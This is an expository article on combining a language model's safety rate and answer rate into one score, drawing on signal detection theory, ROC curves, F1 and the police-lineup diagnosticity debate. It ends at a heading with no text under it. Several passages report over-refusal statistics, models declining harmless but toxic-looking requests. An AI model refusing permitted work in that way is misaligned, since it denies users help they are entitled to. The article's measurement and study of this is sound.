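# Combined scores built from two competing measures: telling real improvement from a shift along a trade-off curve

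## Two measures, one score and the curve between them

A combined score is one number computed from two measures. Evaluators use such scores where a system can fail in two opposite directions. A language model, for example, can comply with a request it should have declined, or decline one it should have answered. An evaluation that counted only wrongful compliance would give full marks to a model that refuses everything, and counting only wrongful refusal would do the same for a model that refuses nothing. When the two measures are combined, by an average, a product or a harmonic mean, neither model gets full marks, and systems are easy to rank. But the combined score can rise either because the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or because it merely became more or less cautious.

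Suppose a hypothetical model has three successive versions. Version A declines 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 64 per cent of harmless ones. Version B declines 95 per cent and answers 85 per cent, and version C scores 91 per cent on both. The average of the two figures rises from 81.5 to 90 to 91. A user with harmless questions will probably think the model got better, but someone worried about harmful requests will notice that C complies with nine times as many of them as A.

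The *safety rate*, *s*, is the share of harmful requests that the model does not comply with, and the *answer rate*, *h*, is the share of harmless requests that it answers. Higher is better for both. Many publications report the complements, for which lower is better: the *harmful-compliance rate*, 1 − *s*, and the *over-refusal rate*, 1 − *h*. A system's *operating point* is its measured pair (*s*, *h*). Version A's operating point is (99, 64).

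The two rates can be plotted on a graph, with the answer rate on the horizontal axis and the safety rate on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100. A perfect model is in the top right corner. A model that refuses everything is in the top left, safe but useless, and a model that answers everything is in the bottom right. A model that decides at random whether to answer, with any fixed probability, falls on the straight line between those two corners, where the average of the two rates is always 50. Version A is close to the top edge, just under two thirds of the way across. B is lower and further right, and C is lower and further right than B.

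A dial that changed only the model's caution would move the operating point from the top left corner to the bottom right. Real models seldom have such a dial, though a system prompt or a score threshold can stand in for it. The point's path would bulge toward the perfect corner if the model could tell the two kinds of request apart at all. This path is the *trade-off curve*, which contains all the operating points the system can reach by changing its caution alone. A *shift along the curve* changes the operating point but leaves the curve in place. A *real improvement* moves the curve itself, so that more of one measure is available at the same level of the other. We therefore need to know whether A, B and C lie on one curve or on three.

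### Why the two measures compete

Both measures depend on the same decision, whether the model refuses a request. The model isn't told which kind of request it has received, so anything that makes it more likely to refuse in general will raise the safety rate and lower the answer rate.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. During training, the models refused more toxic prompts, but they also refused more prompts that only look toxic, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the model's gradients for different prompts. A training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for another, roughly in proportion to that similarity. Toxic and toxic-looking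 prompts had very similar gradients, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed this.

The same pattern appears across models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, plotted 32 models by how often they rejected toxic prompts and how often they rejected safe ones. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, so with few exceptions the models that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more safe ones. Each point is a different model with its own abilities, so the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted through the points is not a trade-off curve in the sense above. Still, the pattern is a reason to be suspicious of progress on a single measure. Over three releases of GPT-3.5-turbo, the over-refusal rate on the benchmark's hard prompts fell from 57 to 38 to 13 per cent, but *OR-Bench* reports that the last release rejected only 62 per cent of toxic prompts and that the gain seems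 to have come with a loss of safety.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory separates ability from caution. It grew out of work on communications and radar equipment and moved into psychology in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*.

The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, a single quantity that may not be visible from outside, and that the decision maker says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, "yes" means refusing and the evidence is evidence of harm. Harmful requests produce more of it on average, but some look innocent, and some harmless requests look alarming, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. Plotting how often each amount of evidence occurs therefore gives two overlapping hills, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, with the threshold as a vertical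 line through them. Refusing a harmful request is a *hit*, and refusing a harmless one is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of the harmful hill's area that lies beyond the line, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share of the harmless hill.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the signal and noise distributions are both normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart. With the threshold half a unit above the noise mean, the hit rate is 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate 31 per cent. Moving the threshold down raises both rates, and moving it up lowers both. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the distributions overlap less.

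The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every position of the threshold. It is the trade-off curve flipped left to right. The hit rate is the safety rate, if every failure to comply counts as a refusal. The false-alarm rate is the over-refusal rate, so the horizontal axis is reversed and the perfect corner is at the top left.

Two numbers then describe a system. *Discriminability*, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks in units of standard deviation. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

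*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into the number of standard deviations below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.975) is 1.96. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite *z*. A common remedy that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of trials.) Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply exactly these formulas to refusals. Since *H* is *s*, *F* is 1 − *h*, and *z*(1 − *h*) equals −*z*(*h*), they simplify to

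*d′* = *z*(*s*) + *z*(*h*)

*c* = ½ [*z*(*h*) − *z*(*s*)]

A lower *c* means a system that needs less evidence before it refuses. For the three invented versions the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Version | *s* | *h* | Average | *z*(*s*) | *z*(*h*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 64 | 81.5 | 2.326 | 0.358 | 2.68 | −0.98 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 90 | 1.645 | 1.036 | 2.68 | −0.30 |
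| C | 91 | 91 | 91 | 1.341 | 1.341 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

All three have the same discriminability. On this model, nothing improved between A and C; the developers only moved the threshold, which raised the average by nearly ten points. If they had moved it further in the same direction, to (85, 95) on the same curve, the average would have dropped back to 90. The average peaks at C because it gives safety rate and answer rate equal weight, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from the curve.

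### Shifts and improvements in real models

Ordinary changes to a model can be almost pure shifts along the curve. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request) for 13 models and kept the requests the same. The average criterion fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.44 with explicit ones, and to 0.36 when the explicit instructions included a fallback rule for doubtful cases. Discriminability barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. The three proprietary models were tested on only about 30 requests each, so the finding comes mostly from the ten open models, which were tested on 850.

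A shift along the curve can also change a model's behavior a lot without changing its combined score. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when, and only when, it should. Their balanced accuracies, which average accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool, even when it was needed, while the other called it most of the time, often for no reason. They told the cases apart about equally well, but the remedy for one would have harmed the other. Dong and colleagues then shifted the criterion of several models by training each on the outputs of a copy whose internal activations they had nudged toward acting. Discriminability did not change significantly. Accuracy rose in models that were initially too reluctant and fell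 in models that were initially too eager, as expected if the score peaks partway along the curve.

Real improvements also occur. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that separates the model's internal representations of toxic prompts from those of prompts that only look toxic, then ran the same safety training. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, the answer rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts rose from 34 to 71 per cent, while the safety rate on a separate set of harmful prompts fell from 95 to 94 per cent. *d′* therefore rose from 1.23 to 2.11. On the old curve, giving up one point of safety would have raised the answer rate far less. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that *d′* depends on which requests an evaluator picks and how hard they are, so it can compare systems on the same test but not across tests.

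A model often improves and shifts along the trade-off curve at the same time. When Dong and colleagues trained models directly on correct answers, discriminability rose and the criterion also moved. In such cases, a combined score can mislead in either direction. Suppose a fourth version of the invented model reaches (99, 75). Its average is 87, four points below C's, so it would look like a step backwards on a leaderboard. Yet its *d′* is 3.00, and with its threshold at the balanced position it would score about 93 on both measures. The developers made the model both better and more cautious, and its average mainly reflects the added caution.

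### What a single operating point leaves open

The conclusion that A, B and C are equally able relies on the formula for *d′*, which assumes that both hills are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either assumption fails, *d′* will vary with the threshold even when the overlap stays the same, and that yes/no data cannot test the assumptions. One operating point supplies two numbers, and the theory uses both to fit its two parameters, so no data are left to check the fit.

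Suppose that in version C the evidence from harmful requests is spread 1.25 times as widely as the evidence from harmless ones. If its developers then made C as cautious as A, so that it answered 64 per cent of harmless requests, it would comply with about 1.7 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 1.0 per cent for A, and the model would have got worse. If the evidence from harmful requests is instead spread 0.8 times as widely, C would comply with about 0.5 per cent at the same setting, and the model would have got better. The three operating points are the same in both cases. One point per system doesn't determine the rest of the curve, so it can't show whether a second system, measured at a different level of caution, lies on that curve, above it or below it.

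A system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Telling a real improvement from a shift along the curve then requires no assumption about hills, because a trade-off curve never rises from left to right, so a point that is higher on both measures cannot lie on the old curve. With the extra stage, the smallest model that Lu and colleagues trained dominates the same model without it. Its safety rate rose from 72 to 81 per cent, and its answer rate rose on all five sets of harmless prompts. None of A, B and C dominates another, since each step between them gains on one measure and loses on the other.

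## The exchange rate a combined score assumes

When neither of two systems dominates the other, their ranking depends on how many points of one measure are worth one point of the other. Every combined score implies such an *exchange rate*, which here is the number of points of answer rate needed to offset a one-point drop in safety rate. The exchange rate is 1 for the plain average. For most other scores it varies with the operating point, but readers can calculate it from the formula.

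### From a formula to a slope

Let *V*(*s*, *h*) be the combined score. The operating points that share one value of *V* form a *level line*, like a contour on a map. If the safety rate changes by a small amount *ds* and the answer rate by *dh*, the score changes by

*dV* = (∂*V*/∂*s*) *ds* + (∂*V*/∂*h*) *dh*

Here ∂*V*/∂*s* is how fast the score rises with *s* while *h* stays fixed, and ∂*V*/∂*h* is how fast it rises with *h* while *s* stays fixed. Along a level line *dV* is zero, so

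*dh*/*ds* = −(∂*V*/∂*s*) / (∂*V*/∂*h*)

The slope is negative because a system that loses safety has to gain answers to keep its score. The exchange rate is the slope without the minus sign. Because the graph has the answer rate on the horizontal axis, the level line is flat when the exchange rate is high and steep when it is low.

For a weighted average, *ws* + (1 − *w*)*h*, the two derivatives are *w* and 1 − *w*, so the exchange rate is *w*/(1 − *w*) everywhere. For the product *sh*, the derivatives are *h* and *s*, so the exchange rate is *h*/*s*. For the harmonic mean, 2*sh*/(*s* + *h*), they are 2*h*²/(*s* + *h*)² and 2*s*²/(*s* + *h*)², so the exchange rate is (*h*/*s*)². For *d′* = *z*(*s*) + *z*(*h*), they are 1/φ(*z*(*s*)) and 1/φ(*z*(*h*)), where φ is the height of the normal curve, so the exchange rate is φ(*z*(*h*))/φ(*z*(*s*)). The table gives the results for the three versions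 of the invented model.

| Score | Exchange rate | At A (99, 64) | At B (95, 85) | At C (91, 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*w* = ½) | *w*/(1 − *w*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, *sh* | *h*/*s* | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | (*h*/*s*)² | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Minimum of *s* and *h* | 0 if *h* is lower, infinite if *s* is lower | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Ratio, *s*/(1 − *h*) | (1 − *h*)/*s* | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
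| *d′* | φ(*z*(*h*))/φ(*z*(*s*)) | 14.0 | 2.26 | 1 |

All three versions lie on one curve of constant *d′*, so the last row is also the rate at which the model can trade safety for answers. At B, the answer rate rises by about 2.26 points for each point of safety lost. The average stays level with a gain of only 1 point, the product with 0.89 and the harmonic mean with 0.80, so all three scores will rise if the developers make B less cautious. The mismatch is much larger at A, where the curve is nearly flat and losing a point of safety adds 14 points to the answer rate.

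The product and the harmonic mean penalize imbalance by making a point on the weaker measure worth more than a point on the stronger one. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it has the same level lines and exchange rate. The minimum is the extreme case, because extra points on the stronger measure don't change the score. Research on police lineups has long used a ratio like the one in the table, as the next section describes.

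In *The Geometry of ROC Space*, Flach (2003) classified the measures used in machine learning by the shape of their level lines, which he called isometrics. Accuracy has straight, parallel lines, so its exchange rate is the same everywhere. The ratio *s*/(1 − *h*) has straight lines that fan out from the corner where the model refuses nothing, so its exchange rate depends on the score. The product, the harmonic mean and *d′* have curved lines, so two systems with the same score can have different exchange rates.

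### When a score ignores caution

We can now say exactly when a score is unaffected by a shift along the curve. Let *h* = *g*(*s*) describe the trade-off curve of a system. As the developers change only its caution, the score takes the values *V*(*s*, *g*(*s*)), and by the chain rule

*dV*/*ds* = ∂*V*/∂*s* + (∂*V*/∂*h*) *g′*(*s*) = (∂*V*/∂*h*) × (*E*ₛcore − *E*curve)

In the brackets, *E*<sub>score</sub> is the score's exchange rate, and *E*<sub>curve</sub> = −*g′*(*s*) is how many points of answer rate the system gains for each point of safety it gives up. Any sensible score rises with the answer rate, so ∂*V*/∂*h* is positive and the sign of the whole expression depends only on the brackets. The score stays constant along the trade-off curve only if the two exchange rates are equal at every point, which makes the curve a level line of the score. A score is therefore unaffected by shifts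 only if the trade-off curves of the systems it ranks are all level lines of the score.

If the trade-off curve doesn't coincide with a level line of the score (a line along which the score is constant), some shifts along the curve change the score. Less caution raises the score when the system gains more answers per point of safety lost than needed to keep the score constant. When it gains fewer, more caution raises the score. The average, the product and the harmonic mean have level lines that are straight or bulge away from the corner where both measures are perfect. For these scores, the best point on an outward-bulging trade-off curve is where a level line just touches it. Some other scores have no such point. For example, if the evidence follows two normal distributions of equal width, the ratio *s*/(1 − *h*) keeps growing as the model refuses less, so a model that refuses almost nothing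 gets the best score.

Versions A, B and C have equal *d′*, but from A to B to C the harmonic mean rises from 0.78 to 0.90 to 0.91, the product from 0.63 to 0.81 to 0.83, and the ratio from 2.75 to 6.3 to 10.1. The average, the product and the harmonic mean treat the two measures alike, so their level lines touch this symmetrical curve at the balanced point, C. Unequal weights move the touching point. A weighted average that gives safety 69 per cent of the weight has an exchange rate of about 2.26, and its level line touches the curve at B. With 93 per cent on safety, the line touches near A, and A, B and C score 96.6, 94.3 and 91, the reverse of the original ranking. Someone who chose the weight after seeing the results could rank any of the three first.

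Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, makes the same point about classifiers in general. Two classifiers can have identical ROC curves and still differ in accuracy or in the F-scores discussed below. He notes that once a classifier is trained, only its threshold can still vary, however many metrics an evaluator computes.

### The curve each score implies

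The condition can also be used to test the score. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, Swets (1986) plotted the level lines of ten indices on the ROC graph. Each line is the ROC curve a system would need for the index to stay constant as the system's threshold moves. Swets argued that an index is valid only if these implied curves have the same form as the curves found in experiments. On this view, every index rests on assumptions, and anyone who prefers a simple formula to signal detection theory is only choosing a different model of the decision.

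Six of the ten indices have straight or nearly straight level lines. One is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which in our terms is *s* + *h* − 1 and has the same level lines as the average. A system with a straight trade-off curve of this kind would identify some harmful requests and some harmless ones with certainty, and would have to guess on the rest because it couldn't tell them apart. Making it more cautious would mean refusing a larger share of those requests, which would trade *h* for *s* at a constant rate.

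That is an odd way to describe a language model. The level line for an average of 90 runs through (100, 80), so a system on it could refuse every harmful request and still answer 80 per cent of harmless ones. But on the curve through A, B and C, the answer rate has already fallen to about 34 per cent when the safety rate reaches 99.9 per cent.

Swets compared the implied curves with measured ones from studies of perception, memory, aptitude tests, lie detection, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. Plotted on *z* scales, the measured curves were close to straight lines, mostly with slopes between 0.7 and 1.0 and occasionally as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5. The three-group model predicts curves of a very different shape, while *d′* predicts straight lines that always have a slope of 1, which corresponds to hills of equal width. For one curve with a lower slope, Swets calculated that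 *d′* would fall from about 2.7 at one end to about 1.3 at the other without any change in ability. He gave a D to the threshold indices, a C to *d′* and its relatives, and a B to indices that allow the slope to vary. None of his data came from language models, so we can't infer the slopes for refusals from his, but the same comparison can be made for any system whose threshold can be moved.

The errors are large enough to matter. On a measured curve with a slope of 0.5, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate falls from about 0.8 to 0.4 as the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which is equivalent to a drop in the average from 90 to 70. Near the balanced point, where both kinds of error are equally common, the indices mostly agree. Swets cites a memory study that reached the same conclusions with this index and with *d′*, but he thinks this is likely only for results close to that point.

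Far from the balanced point, even two good models of the evidence can disagree. The log odds ratio, ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] + ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)], fits hills with a logistic shape, which is slightly taller than the normal and has heavier tails. Swets observes that one would need exceptionally reliable data to tell the two kinds of curve apart. Yet the log odds ratios of A, B and C are 5.17, 4.68 and 4.63, which puts A first, whereas *d′* gave a tie and the average put C ahead. The difference between A and C would vanish if A's safety rate were 98.3 instead of 99 per cent. When rates are that close to 100 per cent, a claim that two systems are equally able depends heavily on the assumed shape of the hills.

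### A steady score from an unsteady system

A mismatched score can also hide a change in caution, because a system that moves roughly along a level line keeps nearly the same score.

Suppose an evaluator tests one model with many wordings of the system prompt. The safety rate and the answer rate each vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between them is −0.9, because wordings that make the model more cautious raise one rate and lower the other. The variance of the average is

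¼ (5² + 5² − 2 × 0.9 × 5 × 5) = 1.25

and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.1 points. Had the two rates been independent, it would have been 3.5. Meanwhile the gap between the two rates, *s* − *h*, has a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the wording hardly matters, though it decides whether the model is strict or lax.

The correlation of −0.9 is invented, but one should expect a negative correlation across prompts because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly move the criterion. The cancellation applies only to real swings in caution. Sampling error remains because evaluators measure the two rates on separate sets of requests, which makes the errors independent.

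In the extreme case, the average doesn't change at all. B has the same average as its mirror image at (85, 95), which complies with three times as many harmful requests. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara warn of the same problem for matching database records in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results*, where they say that different outcomes can produce the same value of a measure and lead an evaluator to select the worse classifier.

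*d′* doesn't show changes in caution either, but the criterion does. The average is more dangerous because a steady value doesn't always mean the same thing. The average barely changes with caution near C but changes a lot near A.

### Rescaling changes the exchange rate

Evaluators often rescale measures with different spreads before combining them, so that neither dominates the total. The two usual methods are *z-scores*, which subtract the mean of all the systems under comparison and divide by their standard deviation, and *min-max scaling*, which sets the lowest system to 0 and the highest to 1. Rescaling by either method is itself a choice of weights, because it changes how much a given gain on each measure adds to the total.

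With z-scores, a point of safety adds 1/σₛ to the total and a point of answer rate adds 1/σₕ, where σₛ and σₕ are the standard deviations across systems. The exchange rate is therefore σₕ/σₛ points of answer rate per point of safety. With min-max scaling, it is the range of the answer rates divided by the range of the safety rates. Under either method, each point counts for more on a measure where the systems barely differ, whether or not anyone cares about those small differences.

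Across A, B and C, the safety rate varies by 8 points and the answer rate by 27, so min-max scaling raises the exchange rate from 1 to about 3.4. B now comes first with 64 out of 100, and A and C tie at 50. Z-scores give an exchange rate of about 3.5 and rank the versions B, A, C, so C comes last despite having the best plain average.

These exchange rates also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds a lax model at (40, 99). The safety rates now have a range of 59 points and the answer rates a range of 35, so the exchange rate drops to about 0.6 points of answer rate per point of safety. C scores 82 and overtakes B, which scores 77, even though neither has changed and the new model only ties for last place.

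A fixed scale avoids this dependence on the field but can still change the exchange rate drastically. Suppose an evaluator regards any safety rate below 90 per cent as worthless, rescales the range from 90 to 100 to fill the whole scale, and multiplies the result by the answer rate. The score is then proportional to (*s* − 90)*h*, and its exchange rate is *h*/(*s* − 90). At B, this is 17 points of answer rate per point of safety, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary product. The rescaling also moves version A from last place to first. Multiplying a measure by a constant, by contrast, leaves the level lines of a product unchanged, though it changes those of an average or a harmonic mean.

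Even switching from success rates to error rates can change which version scores best. The ranking by average stays the same, because the mean error rate is 100% minus the mean success rate. But the product of the two error rates, (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*), has an exchange rate of (1 − *h*)/(1 − *s*), which is 3 at B and 36 at A. A has the lowest product of errors, so it is the best of the three versions by this measure, whereas C scored best on the product of the two success rates.

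### Precision, recall and the mix of requests

The best-known use of the harmonic mean is the *F1 score*, or *F-measure*, which combines precision and recall instead of *s* and *h*. If refusing is the positive decision, *recall* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which is the safety rate. *Precision* is the share of refused requests that are harmful. It depends on the test as well as the model, because a test with more harmless requests gives the model more chances to refuse wrongly.

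Let *r* be the number of harmless requests for each harmful one. A formula that Flach derived for classifiers becomes, in our notation,

F1 = 2*s* / [*s* + *r*(1 − *h*) + 1]

Its exchange rate is [1 + *r*(1 − *h*)]/(*rs*). The next table applies both formulas to the same three operating points and varies only the mix of requests.

| Harmful share of the test | F1 of A | F1 of B | F1 of C | Exchange rate at B |
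|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 9.63 |

Version C scores highest on a test with few harmful requests, and version A scores highest on a test with many. The evaluator set the exchange rate, probably without meaning to, by choosing the share of harmful requests in the test. The score also depends on which decision counts as positive. On the test with 10 per cent harmful requests, C scores 0.67 if refusing is the positive decision and 0.95 if answering is.

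Plain accuracy has the same weakness. It is a weighted average of *s* and *h* in which the weight on safety equals the share of harmful requests in the test. If 10 per cent of requests are harmful, a point of safety counts a ninth as much as a point of answers, and a model that refuses nothing is 90 per cent accurate. Swets traces the use of accuracy to an 1884 evaluation of tornado forecasts. A year later, a critic pointed out that a forecaster with no skill could score as high as the share of the more common outcome.

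F1 has the same problem. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, reports that developers of language-processing software could raise the F-score by making a system guess. The word "water" is a noun roughly 90 per cent of the time. A system that always labels it a noun has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent for nouns, though it can't tell nouns from verbs. Any weighted average of the two is at least 90 per cent. A system that tried to find the verbs might mislabel a few nouns and score lower.

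Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object to F1 on different grounds. They show by rearranging its formula that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, with a weight on recall of

*p* = (number of true positives + number of misses) / (number of actual positives + number of predicted positives)

The numerator is the number of actual positives. In a test with 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, version A refuses 423 requests in total and version C refuses 172. The weight on recall is therefore 100/(100 + 423), or 19 per cent, for A, and 100/(100 + 172), or 37 per cent, for C. Hand and Christen call this difference in weights a fundamental flaw. They argue that the relative importance of recall and precision should depend on the problem and the user, and that using F1 in effect means judging each method by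 a different standard.

The algebra is correct but not decisive, because F1 is also the same function of precision and recall for every system, and an evaluator might want an exchange rate that varies. According to *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose 1979 textbook on information retrieval is the source of the measure, supposed that users become less willing to give up precision for recall the more recall they already have. His general version, F*β*, has a parameter *β* for how much more important recall is than precision. Its exchange rate is *β*² × (precision/recall)² points of precision per point of recall. With *β* = 2 and equal precision and recall, a point of recall counts for four points of precision, not the two a reader might expect.

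The criticism is stronger when nobody has deliberately chosen the exchange rate. Christen and colleagues found that many publications give no reason for using the F-measure, or only that others in the field use it. The exchange rate is then accidental, and the weights that Hand and Christen calculated show that it depends on how often the system gives a positive result.

Hand and Christen also say that F1 compares systems fairly if they all make the same number of positive predictions. For refusals, this means setting the thresholds so that each model refuses the same number of requests in the test. F1 is then hardly needed, because if one model catches more harmful requests with the same number of refusals, it must also refuse fewer harmless ones. It is better on both measures, so every reasonable score will rank it higher. Hand and Christen add that the shared refusal count should reflect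 how much the user cares about recall and precision, but concede that users find this hard to quantify.

### What the system faces and what the evaluator values

The score and the curve each have an exchange rate, and the evaluator has a third, which is how many answers they are willing to give up for a point of safety. It may be higher or lower than either of the other two. Much of the disagreement about combined scores comes from using a single number to represent both the curve and the evaluator's preferences.

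The exchange rate along the curve is a property of the system and the test, while the evaluator's exchange rate is a value judgment. In the equal-width normal model, the curve's rate equals *e* raised to the power −*c* × *d′*, so it is 1 when the criterion is at the midpoint and grows quickly as the model becomes more cautious. If an evaluator would accept a loss of up to three points of answers for one more point of safety, more caution is worthwhile at B, where gaining that point means giving up only about 2.26 points of answers. The best setting for this evaluator is about (96, 82), where the curve's exchange rate reaches 3 and further caution is no longer worthwhile.

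A score meant to describe ability should have level lines that match the trade-off curve, so that a change in caution alone does not affect it. If the score is meant to express value, its level lines should match the evaluator's preferences, and it should change with caution, because a shift along the curve can make a model more or less useful. One score could serve both purposes only for an evaluator who did not mind how cautious the model was. The rise in the average from A to C is a real gain for someone who values the two rates equally, but a developer would be wrong to present it as evidence that the model has learned to tell requests apart.

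Flach draws a related distinction between the *expected skew ratio*, which is how positives and negatives should trade off where the system will be used, and the *effective skew ratio*, which is the slope of a metric's level line at a given point. The two are equal everywhere for accuracy but generally differ for the F-measure, so a developer who optimizes the F-measure may make trade-offs that the intended users would not choose.

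The distinction also explains why experts can give opposite advice about one formula. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, recommends a measure called *informedness* in place of accuracy and F1. With two classes, it is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is zero for the system that always guesses "noun" and does not depend on the mix of cases. Powers calls it unbiased, but Swets put the same index among those deserving a D. Informedness gives no credit for guessing, as Powers wanted, but it does not stay constant as the threshold moves, which Swets required. It rises from 0.63 for A to 0.80 for B and 0.82 for C.

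Informedness is easier to defend as an expression of value. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, points out that lines of equal cost on the ROC graph are straight and parallel. If every mistake of a given kind has the same cost, the right score for the evaluator's purposes is a weighted average of *s* and *h*, even though no plausible system has a straight trade-off curve. A product or a harmonic mean suits only someone who values a further point of *s* or *h* differently depending on the rates already reached.

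Equal weights are still a choice about how bad each kind of error is. Informedness, like the plain average, treats getting all the harmful requests wrong as exactly as bad as getting all the harmless ones wrong. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests, one percentage point of safety rate is 1 request and one percentage point of answer rate is 99. An evaluator who averages the two rates for that population is therefore treating compliance with one harmful request as equally bad as refusing 99 harmless ones.

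## Two disputes over combined scores: police lineups and reaction times

Psychologists have argued for decades about combined scores in research on eyewitnesses, reasoning and reaction times. In each case, the level lines of a popular score did not match the trade-off curve of the people it measured, so a change in caution could look like a change in ability. The eyewitness score influenced how police departments collect evidence.

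### Two ways to show a lineup

A photo lineup contains one suspect, who may be guilty or innocent, and several *fillers*, similar-looking people who are not suspects. In a *simultaneous* lineup, the witness sees all the photos at once and either picks one or rejects them all. In a *sequential* lineup, the witness sees one photo at a time and answers yes or no to each. The original version, which Lindsay and Wells proposed in 1985, ends at the first yes. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) explains that the sequential format was meant to make witnesses judge each face against memory, because witnesses who see all the faces together may pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't there.

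To test a lineup procedure, researchers stage or film a crime, then show some witnesses a lineup that includes the culprit and others a lineup with an innocent suspect instead. The *diagnosticity ratio* is the share of the first group who identify the culprit divided by the share of the second group who identify the innocent suspect. It is the ratio *s*/(1 − *h*) from the previous section, with identifying a suspect in place of refusing a request.

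In 2011, Steblay, Dysart and Wells published a meta-analysis of 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 participants. The ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones, so they concluded that an identification from a sequential lineup was 1.34 times as diagnostic of guilt. Other researchers had already reached similar conclusions and urged police to switch. By 2013, about a third of US police departments used sequential lineups, and Kaesler and colleagues report that Canada and the United Kingdom also adopted versions of them.

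### Why the ratio rises with caution

As the previous section showed, the level lines of this ratio are straight and fan out from one corner, which here is the point where witnesses never identify anyone. Witnesses who became cautious enough to halve their false identifications would stay on the same line only if they also lost half of their correct ones.

Signal detection theory instead predicts that the ratio of correct to false identification rates rises as a witness's threshold gets stricter, even if the witness's memory stays the same. Suppose a witness sees a single suspect and has a *d′* of 2. At one threshold, the witness identifies 84 per cent of guilty suspects and 16 per cent of innocent ones, a ratio of 5.3. At a stricter threshold, the figures are 69 and 6.7 per cent, and the ratio is 10.3. At an even stricter one, they are 50 and 2.3 per cent, and the ratio is 22.

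The answer therefore depends on the shape of the real curve, which researchers can trace by asking witnesses how confident they are. Counting only the most confident identifications gives the strictest point on the curve, and adding less confident ones gives more lenient points. The resulting curves bend, as they do in experiments on memory and perception. By 2014, four sets of studies with 5,411 participants in total had compared the two lineups by their ROC curves. None found an advantage for sequential lineups. Several experiments found one for simultaneous lineups, though Kaesler and colleagues note that others found no clear difference.

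Kaesler and colleagues' own experiment shows how the ratio misleads. They showed 589 people a short video of a woman and then one of the two kinds of lineup, each with six faces. The results below are based on their published counts, with a sixth of the wrong choices in culprit-absent lineups treated as identifications of the innocent suspect.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit identified | 71% | 58% |
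| Innocent suspect identified | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Diagnosticity ratio | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Estimated discriminability | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Estimated threshold for choosing | 1.16 | 1.41 |

The ratio is higher for the sequential lineup. The two lineups differ significantly in their estimated thresholds but not in estimated discriminability. Witnesses who saw one face at a time needed more evidence before choosing anyone, which was enough to raise the ratio.

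The ratio is useful to a juror who has to weigh an identification that a witness has already made. If half of all suspects are guilty, a ratio of 7.72 means that an identified suspect is guilty 89 per cent of the time, and 5.78 means 85 per cent. Levi (2016), in *Is ROC analysis a tool that should replace probative analysis in studying lineups?*, defends this kind of analysis and holds that ROC curves offer less useful information. But a police department choosing a procedure needs to know which one catches more culprits at the same rate of false identifications. The ratio doesn't show this, because the department could also raise it by keeping simultaneous lineups and disregarding hesitant identifications.

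### What a lineup's ROC curve measures

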